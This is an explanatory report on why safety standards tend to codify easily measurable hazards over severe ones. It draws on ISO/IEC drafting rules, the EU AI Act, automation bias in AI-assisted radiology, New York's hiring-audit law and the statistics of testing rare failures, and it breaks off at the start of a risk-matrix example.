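# Why safety standards end up codifying measurable minor hazards over severe ones

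## What does it mean for a standard to cover a hazard?

A safety standard sets out what makes a product, workplace or process acceptably safe. Laws tend to state the duty broadly, such as selling safe machines or keeping workers from harm. These duties are too broad to inspect directly, so engineers break them down into points an inspector can check, such as the height of a guardrail, the temperature of a handle or the presence of a stop button. Critics say this process favours hazards that are easy to measure, so a standard can spend pages on a minor hazard and a sentence on a severe one, even when its drafters know about both. They make this complaint about industrial safety and drug regulation, and are making it again now that standards bodies are writing requirements for artificial intelligence.

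A hazard is a possible source of harm. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, however likely it is, and risk combines probability with severity. A hazard is measurable if there is an agreed test for it that gives a repeatable result in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. The cost condition excludes many things that researchers can measure once in a laboratory but inspectors could not measure on every product.

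### Standards bodies and regulators

Standards bodies bring experts together to agree on a text but, unlike regulators, have no power to enforce law. Two of the main international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a drafting manual, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2018). It defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus, has a recognised body's approval and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement, which is an objectively verifiable criterion that a company must meet without deviation before claiming to conform.

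A standard is binding only through a law or contract that refers to it. In the European Union, this follows a set procedure, which the European Commission describes in its answers to common questions about AI standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), whose committees draft it. The committee for AI is JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission finds that it reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This creates a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume anyone who follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

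Companies may still ignore a harmonised standard and prove safety some other way. CEN-CENELEC describe standards as voluntary. In practice, though, companies are strongly drawn to using them. *European harmonised standards*, from the European Institute of Public Administration, examines the Dutch government's checklist for the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The checklist's first step is to find the harmonised standards that apply, and it mentions no other way to prove safety. A manufacturer who follows it may well never think about a hazard that the standard omits.

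Citation does not mean that a standard is complete. According to *How Standards Become Harmonised Under EU Law*, from the British standards body BSI, the presumption of conformity extends only to clauses that address specific legal requirements. *Presumption of conformity*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warns that a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect.

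### From a legal duty to an inspector's decision

A doctor who reads mammograms with the help of an AI system sometimes accepts a wrong answer from the system when the doctor would have been right alone. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists who believe they come from an AI, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because no real AI was involved, these figures show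 how doctors respond to what they believe is machine advice, not how often a working product misleads them. A randomised trial of a real chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who used it and those who did not. But that analysis compared the notes in general and did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong. The size of the hazard in ordinary practice remains uncertain.

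A regulator can act on a hazard only if some law applies to the product, so a hazard can go uncovered because no law does. In the EU, one usually does. Most AI medical devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to assess products, and Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this makes them "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for AI inside such products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended text.

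In the United States, more software falls outside device regulation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, reproduced in Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software*, is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on that recommendation. Device regulation does not cover the hazards of software that meets all the conditions. The regulator's view of automation bias has changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency's 2026 guidance dropped automation bias from one of the conditions, while an analysis in the National Law Review notes that the same guidance now considers the level of automation and the doctor's time pressure under the condition about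 independent review.

Scope decisions can also exclude a severe hazard that is easy to picture. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person. In 2026 EU legislators took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that legislation does not guarantee.

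Even when the law applies, its wording can narrow the hazard it covers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers (the companies that develop or sell the system) must enable human overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but not to reduce it. The duty also falls expressly on the provider alone, although the hospital largely controls workload, tiredness and training, which are among the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should be read as requiring effective measures, but they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, in which case a concern about missed cancers could lead only to a paragraph in the user manual.

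A draft European standard on human oversight, which DIN, the German standards institute, lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Together they take up less than a page. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026.

The kind of testing a standard requires will matter more than the heading it appears under. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests. In the simplest, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been made aware of overtrust and has received training, and that there is a stop button. In the most demanding, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The experiment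 gets much closer to the harm, but it needs specialists, its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. The paper suggests starting with the checklist and moving to an experiment where the answers leave doubt.

Even a good experiment can test for the wrong errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A test that consists only of wrong suggestions would miss errors of omission.

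The last step is a decision by a notified body, if one is available. Team-NB, the association of these bodies, warns that those for medical devices may need fresh designation under the AI Act, and complains that almost two years that could have been used to set this up were largely wasted. Once the device is in hospitals, an authority that suspects automation bias will struggle to prove it. One misread mammogram is not enough, since doctors also make mistakes without the device. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proof usually requires looking at many decisions, that re-enacting them as an experiment would probably cost too much, and that courts would have to rely on expert testimony.

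### Four degrees of coverage

The statement "the standard covers automation bias" is ambiguous because coverage has both breadth and depth. Breadth is how often standards address a hazard, and depth is how specific their measures against it are. Depth has roughly four degrees.

The weakest form of coverage is a mention. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard for the AI Act, gives examples of hazards in an annex. The annex is "informative", which means it helps readers understand the text but adds no requirements for companies.

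A duty to consider a hazard goes further. The main text of the same draft requires providers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Medical device makers have long worked this way under ISO 14971, published in an American edition as AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019). An inspector can check that a company did the analysis, but two companies can reach different answers about the same hazard and both conform.

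When a requirement has a test, the inspector checks the product or its use directly. The AI Act's stop button is easy to check because the inspector can press it and see whether the system halts in a safe state.

A numerical limit specifies how much is too much. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider sets its own limit: each minority group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men get interviews, the rates are 0.30 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.75, and the tool fails. That doesn't settle whether the tool discriminated. EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics, and a supervisor might consider the process fair because the gap is only one interview. The ratio is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the harm itself. The four degrees therefore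 rank rules by how specific they are, not by how well they protect people, since a lax limit can do less good than a thorough analysis under a duty to consider.

### Severity and measurability

Hazards vary separately in how severe they are and how easily they can be measured, as one example of each combination shows.

| | Measurable | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A pressure vessel bursts. The maker can fill it beyond its working pressure and see whether it holds. | An AI system steers a doctor past a cancer. No agreed, affordable test exists. |
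| **Minor** | A handle gets hot enough to redden the skin. A thermometer settles it. | An office worker's skill fades a little each time software takes over a task. |

A hazard's classification can change. Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in an experiment, and if a committee agreed on an affordable version of that experiment, the risk of a doctor being misled would count as measurable.

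Critics think the hot handle gets too much attention in standards and the missed cancer too little. The burst vessel and the fading skill are more useful for finding out why. If measurability drives coverage, standards should cover the vessel in detail and the cancer thinly. If severity drives it, they should cover both in detail, and the handle and the fading skill only a little.

"Minor" here describes the worst single event a hazard can cause, and many people would dispute the label. By that measure, a CV-sorting tool that wrongly rejects an applicant is a minor hazard compared with an exploding vessel, even though the applicant may lose a year's income. The total harm can also be large. A tool that screened ten million applications and wrongly rejected one in a hundred would turn away 100,000 people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring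 as high-risk uses, alongside robot-assisted surgery. The pages a standard devotes to discrimination are therefore poor evidence that its priorities are wrong. Discrimination can also be hard to measure, because fairness has several definitions and, as Langer and colleagues note, no system can satisfy all of them at once.

### Three claims

The complaint that standards favour measurable hazards contains three separate claims, and critics often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

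The most modest claim is that measurable hazards get more detailed rules. This is partly true by definition, because if a requirement has to be verifiable, a count of requirements will favour measurable hazards whatever the committee cares about. A fair comparison would also count places where a standard only mentions a hazard or imposes a duty to consider it, and would compare hazards of similar severity. The claim would be false if hazards without an agreed test had equally specific rules, for instance on design, staffing or training.

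A stronger claim is that measurability predicts coverage better than severity does. Testing this would require rating a set of hazards on both, preferably before reading the standards, and seeing which rating better matches what the standards contain. The claim would be weakened if severity did as well or better, or if the advantage of measurability disappeared after allowing for other explanations, such as how often a hazard occurs, what it costs to control or whether a recent accident put it in the news. A hazard may also be measurable because standards cover it, since committees and companies pay for tests of hazards that already worry them. Rating how measurable each hazard was before drafting began would reduce that problem.

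Another claim is that rules on measurable hazards draw effort away from severe ones. This claim matters most for safety, and the text of a standard cannot settle it. A lopsided standard may do no damage if licensing, liability or a company's own engineers take care of the severe hazards. Testing the claim requires comparing engineering hours, budgets and inspection visits before and after a new rule on a measurable hazard takes effect, and against similar firms that did not face the rule. The claim would be weaker if work on severe hazards held steady or grew after the rule took effect, perhaps because inspectors who came to check the handles also noticed the pressure vessel.

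## Which rules and incentives favour hazards that can be tested?

International standards favour testable hazards partly because drafters may include only verifiable requirements. Clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, sets this rule, and clause 3.3.3 makes objective verifiability part of the definition of a requirement. The ninth edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) is in force. Its clause 5.5 is unchanged from the 2018 edition, and the new edition of Part 1, which covers committee procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026), still refers to the 2021 text.

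### The drafting rules

Under clause 5.5, a committee cannot require a part to be "sufficiently strong", because two inspectors could disagree about what is sufficient. It has to specify a load and how to apply it. It also cannot specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless it knows of a test that can confirm the claim "in a reasonably short time". A manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test.

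Suppose a committee wants the emergency stop button on a robot arm to last fifteen years. Without a test that ages the button quickly and realistically, the committee has to drop the fifteen years and require only that the button works on the day of the inspection, even if it knows that worn-out buttons are the greater danger. If the failure is also rare, a short test is even less likely to catch it.

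The worn button can still appear in the standard, because clause 5.5 restricts only requirements. The committee can recommend replacing the button every five years, or describe the wear in an informative annex. But a company can ignore both and still claim to conform. The clause therefore usually weakens the standard's coverage of an untestable hazard rather than removing the hazard from the text.

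Clause 5.4 adds a preference for performance requirements over design requirements. In ISO/IEC's example, a design requirement for a table would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would call for the table to pass stability and strength tests. Performance requirements leave manufacturers free to invent better tables, but each one needs a test, which according to the same clause can be complicated, costly and slow. If drafters cannot work out what performance to ask for, they may name a material or product instead, provided they also accept anything proved equally suitable. For example, a committee with no quick test for how a crane hook will age could specify the type of steel.

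Performance requirements can leave gaps. For example, a table that passes tests for strength and stability may still have a hinge that crushes a child's fingers. In clause 5.4, ISO/IEC therefore warns committees not to "inadvertently" omit important features. In 2021 it narrowed the warning to features "relevant to the scope of the document". Even the older, broader wording addressed only accidental omissions, so it does not help when a committee knows about a feature but cannot test it.

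Some lesser rules also favour hazards that can be tested. When a test method suits several kinds of product, committees must publish it as a separate document and refer to it from each product standard. Covering a hazard may then take one line if a test has already been published, but a research project if there is no test. Committees may explain why they included a characteristic but do not have to. A reader who finds a hazard missing often cannot tell whether the committee thought it unimportant, could not test it or never discussed it.

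### The case for verifiable requirements

Without clause 5.5, much would depend on which inspector a company got. If a standard asked for "adequate" protection against doctors relying too heavily on an AI system, one notified body might accept a paragraph in the user manual while another demanded a six-month trial, and companies would soon learn which to approach. Under a verifiable requirement, competitors face the same test. A company can also find out whether its product will pass before paying for a production line. If an inspector refuses the product anyway, the company can repeat the test and show the result to a court. Small firms probably gain most from this, since they can least afford to negotiate over what "adequate" means. The public gains too, because a lenient inspector has more trouble approving a machine that measurably fails.

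International trade strengthens the case for testable requirements, because an inspector on another continent has only the text of the standard to rely on. Under Clause 4 of the Directives, the purpose of standards is to provide clear and unambiguous provisions that help trade and communication, and qualified people should be able to understand the text even if they took no part in drafting it.

The drawback of the rule is that it selects hazards by how well they can be tested. Clause 5.5 makes no exception for severe hazards, so a committee with a good test for a hot handle and none for a missed cancer may write a requirement only for the handle. Under Clause 4, however, committees are asked to use all available knowledge, be complete within their scope and consider market conditions. A note to the clause describes a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay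 for.

However, a requirement can be verifiable even when the harm is not measurable, because an inspector can check whether a company has taken a required step. The Directives usually favour tests on the finished product over rules about manufacturing, but they name pressure vessels as a case where the process may need inspection. A vessel can pass its pressure test with a weld flaw that will grow over years of use. An inspector can watch the welding, check the welder's qualifications and read the records. Similarly, a standard can require a hospital supplier to train staff or analyse risks, and some regimes require more of these steps where the possible harm is worse.

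A company can follow every process requirement and still sell a dangerous product. But a committee that cannot measure a severe harm could usually have written process requirements for it, which limits how much clause 5.5 can explain. If the committee did not write them, there must be some further reason, such as cost or a failure to agree.

### Agreement in committee

ISO and IEC committees work by consensus, which Part 1 defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained and must try in good faith to resolve it, but objectors have no veto.

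National standards bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that take an active part in the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty participating members are the only voters, eight votes against block it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

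A test method is easier to agree on than a disputed danger. A manufacturer's delegate and a consumer delegate may disagree about how serious a burn from a hot handle is, but they can agree on where to put the thermometer and how long to wait. They can then compromise on a temperature limit. Compromise is much harder when they disagree about whether a danger exists. If one side believes that doctors who work with AI will gradually lose the ability to read scans alone, and the other side calls this speculation, any clause on the subject burdens people who see no benefit in it. The voting rule is a smaller disadvantage for hazards that are hard to measure. A delegate may vote against a draft because it ignores a grave hazard, but the vote counts only if the delegate gives technical reasons, which are easier to write with measurements.

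Deadlines make this worse. Under rules that ISO (2026) announced in May and put into effect on 5 October 2026, a project that has not reached approval within 36 months faces automatic cancellation, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. A committee still arguing in its third year about how to test one hazard has a strong reason to drop that clause and save the rest of the standard.

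A committee can instead publish a Technical Specification, a document for subjects that are still developing or on which members cannot yet agree, and this may contain requirements. The lack of a veto can also help clauses on severe hazards survive, since a manufacturer who dislikes one cannot block it alone. The rules still give committees a motive to prefer testable hazards, but how often committees act on it cannot be learned from the rules alone. To find out, researchers would need the drafts and minutes that record which clauses committees proposed and why they dropped them.

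### How a firm divides its effort

The rules above affect what a standard contains. The more serious complaint is that rules on measurable hazards draw a firm's effort away from severe ones. The best-known theoretical support for this is an economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), in which an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

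Holmstrom and Milgrom's central result is that an employer should reward a task less, and sometimes not at all, when competing tasks are harder to measure. In their home renovation example, the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. The best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because the bonus would lead the builder to stop taking care.

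A simplified numerical example applies the idea to safety. A firm puts effort *a* into a measured hazard and effort *b* into an unmeasured one. Each unit of *a* earns it a reward *w*, for instance because customers buy only products that pass the test. Each unit of *b* earns it 1 through avoided accidents and a good reputation, whatever the rules require. Its total gain is *wa* + *b*, and its cost is (*a*² + *b*²)/2 + 0.5*ab*. Because of the squared terms, each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The final term means that work on one hazard makes work on the other more expensive, as happens when both need the same engineers.

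The firm adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

- for the measured hazard, *w* = *a* + 0.5*b*
- for the unmeasured hazard, 1 = *b* + 0.5*a*

The condition for the unmeasured hazard gives *b* = 1 − 0.5*a*. Substituting this into the other equation gives *w* = 0.75*a* + 0.5, so *a* = (4*w* − 2)/3 and *b* = (4 − 2*w*)/3.

| Reward *w* | Effort on the measured hazard, *a* | Effort on the unmeasured hazard, *b* | Total effort |
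|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

As the reward doubles, the firm stops working on the unmeasured hazard, but its total effort rises by half, so it could truthfully report that it was working harder on safety than ever before.

Standards usually set a pass mark instead of paying by the unit, but the result is much the same. A rule that forces *a* up by one unit lowers *b* by half a unit, because *b* = 1 − 0.5*a* still holds. The rule has no effect on a firm that already exceeds the pass mark.

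Leaving aside the cost of the effort, the rule increases total harm only if a unit of *b* prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of *a*. The rule is probably worth having if the two hazards are about equally severe, but it may not be if the measured hazard is a hot handle and the unmeasured one could kill. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a condition of the same form and show that, beyond that threshold, the best reward for the measured task can be negative.

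This result holds only if the 0.5 in the cost term is positive. If it is zero, the firm always chooses *b* = 1 and nothing is displaced. If it is −0.5, work on one hazard makes work on the other cheaper, and *b* becomes (4 + 2*w*)/3. Raising the reward *w* from 1 to 1.5 to 2 then raises *b* from 2.00 to 2.33 to 2.67. This could happen if a firm hired a safety engineer to get its guardrails through inspection and the engineer then looked at the pressure vessels too. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teaching, where the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if the tested and untested skills support each other.

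So the model cannot establish that safety rules displace effort, but it gives a reason to check whether work on the two hazards competes for the same people and money. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns how firms organise and pay staff. Studies of electronics companies, for example, found that the companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. That finding fits the theory, but it comes from a very different setting from a chemical plant.

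The model also suggests two remedies. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the rest. A firm could likewise put the two hazards under separate teams, though this would help only if the teams had separate budgets. A legislator could also raise the firm's stake in the unmeasured hazard, for instance by making the firm liable for accidents. In the example, raising the gain from *b* from 1 to 1.5 brings *b* back up to 0.67 even when *w* is 2.

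### New York's hiring law

Public authorities can favour what is easy to compute even when no drafting manual requires it. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, amid concern about software that screens job applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview tool entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law requires the audit to test for unequal effects by race and sex. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out how to calculate those effects in rules it issued in 2023.

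According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor of a tool that selects applicants calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex category, in the same way as the ratio in the 80% rule described earlier. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The calculation does not test whether the tool can judge who would do the job well. A tool that assigned scores at random would do very well, since every group would have about the same chance of scoring above the median.

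The law also sets no minimum ratio, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the agency as confirming that employers need not take any specific action on the results. ISO/IEC would not allow this in a safety standard. Its Directives let drafters of standards for complex products ask suppliers only to state performance data, but forbid this for health and safety requirements.

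The audit also does not cover discrimination by disability, age or pregnancy. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Using the median can also hide bias when an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants.

Measurability explains some of these choices, such as the law's use of the race and sex categories that employers already report to the federal government. It does not explain why the law omits age, which is about as easy to record as sex. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had helped to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law.

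For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published the notice that the law requires for applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An outsider cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the rules.

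In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the agency enforcing New York City's AI hiring law had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose AI use or post audits, according to a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). RiskTemplate reports that the agency found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still pointing out these gaps to employers.

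The published audits are hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier looked at a smaller set of 13 reports and found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the 13 reports averaged about thirty ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to count an audit in the 53%.

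Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of the applicants in the most successful group. The reported ratio would be 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the less successful group, its true selection rate could be between 40/150 and 90/150, and the ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. On this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

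Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. One auditor generated the scores with a random number function. An employer may also use data pooled from other companies, so its audit can include little or no data from its own hiring. The rules require auditors to compare every group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to compare. The agency had chosen a figure that is easy to compute, but had not ensured that different auditors would get the same result.

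Local Law 144 and its rules are therefore fair evidence that lawmakers and regulators choose convenient data and numbers, and weaker evidence that measurability alone decides what they leave out. Whether the ratio displaced other work remains unclear, because the studies counted notices and recalculated ratios but did not track whether employers had put less effort into preventing bias against disabled or older applicants since the law took effect. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which could examine outcomes that the ratio does not measure.

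## Why do rare, severe harms defeat ordinary tests and risk scores?

Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a committee can require a level of reliability only if a test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. For a rare failure, the required test time follows from a few lines of algebra.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, which means that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures cannot conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means less than 5%, so the largest value the tester cannot rule out satisfies

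(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When no adverse event has occurred in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 operations without a death. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 2,000.

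The 95% in this calculation means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is easy to mistake this for a 95% chance that the product is safe, which would also depend on how likely the product was to be safe before the test.

Good products can also fail long tests. A product that fails once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than a target of 1 in 10,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials.

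### A billion hours

The usual limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure, the worst of aviation's severity classes, per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this limit is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on board.

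By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand machines would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but the systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

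Engineers normally fix each fault as it appears, and they can use the record of failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But if the trend continued, the last fault that needed fixing to meet the flight target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

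Successive repairs improve reliability less and less because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system they studied, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

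The calculations of test length are proven, provided that the failure rate is constant, but the broader claim that no other method can close the gap is argued rather than proven. Butler and Finelli allow that someone might find a formula that needs only moderate testing, though they think it unlikely. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

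### Attempts to shorten the test

Skipping the idle time between inputs can speed up testing for some systems. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could meet Butler and Finelli's target after about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip. Someone must also check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

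Cheap computing has since made very long tests feasible. If 10,000 simulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but say the doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the kind of storm that causes the failure, more failure-free hours in it will not reduce that chance.

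Engineers can shorten many mechanical tests by overloading the product, as they do with pressure vessels. They can rarely do the same with software, because it tends to fail on a particular combination of inputs, and testers have nothing comparable to pressure that they can increase to trigger the failure sooner.

Evidence from before the test can also help, although the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on that evidence. Suppose a program either practically never fails or fails once in a million hours. One engineer starts out 99% sure that it practically never fails, and another is 50% sure. Either kind of program would almost certainly survive 1,000 hours, so a test of that length with no failures raises the first engineer's confidence only to 99.001% and the second's to 50.025%.

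The confidence needs a basis, such as the record of the company's development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short.

Researchers on self-driving cars have developed a more cautious way to use such evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the method makes the least favourable assumptions that fit it (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this can reduce the required test miles to a feasible number if confidence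 is already fairly high, but each software version still needs some road testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged version, which limits the cars' exposure at first and allows more as safe operation builds up. The public then bears part of the risk of the test, though less than if every car went on sale at once.

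Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately pessimistic limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, if 30 patients had a new operation and none died, a hospital that used 3/*n* as its estimate would put the death rate at 10%. It might then keep using an old operation that it knew killed 5% of patients.

Redundancy looks more powerful in theory. For example, three teams can write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

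But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than expected if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never meet may get the same ones wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, nevertheless find clear evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one.

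Testers cannot show how much more reliable several versions are than one. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, shared failures would occur about once in 3 billion hours. But even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably find no shared failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

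### What certifiers do without a number

Aviation's software guidance shows how a standard can respond when nobody can test for a severe failure. It set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that the available methods for estimating them did not give enough confidence, and instead gave guidelines on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this well short of the assurance needed, because a very low failure rate remained the goal but nobody had to show that the software met it.

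IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics and software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. The standard also calls for stricter development practices where more is at stake. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still did not agree on what reliability a company could claim after following those practices.

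Both documents cover the severe hazard with rules about the company's process, so the hazard's measurability affected the kind of rule more than whether a rule existed.

### Scores from 1 to 5

When nobody can run the test, organisations often ask experts to assess the risk and record their judgment in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, each often scored from 1 to 5. Some organisations multiply the two scores to rank their hazards. The resulting ranking can be badly wrong, as in the following example of a company with three hazards.

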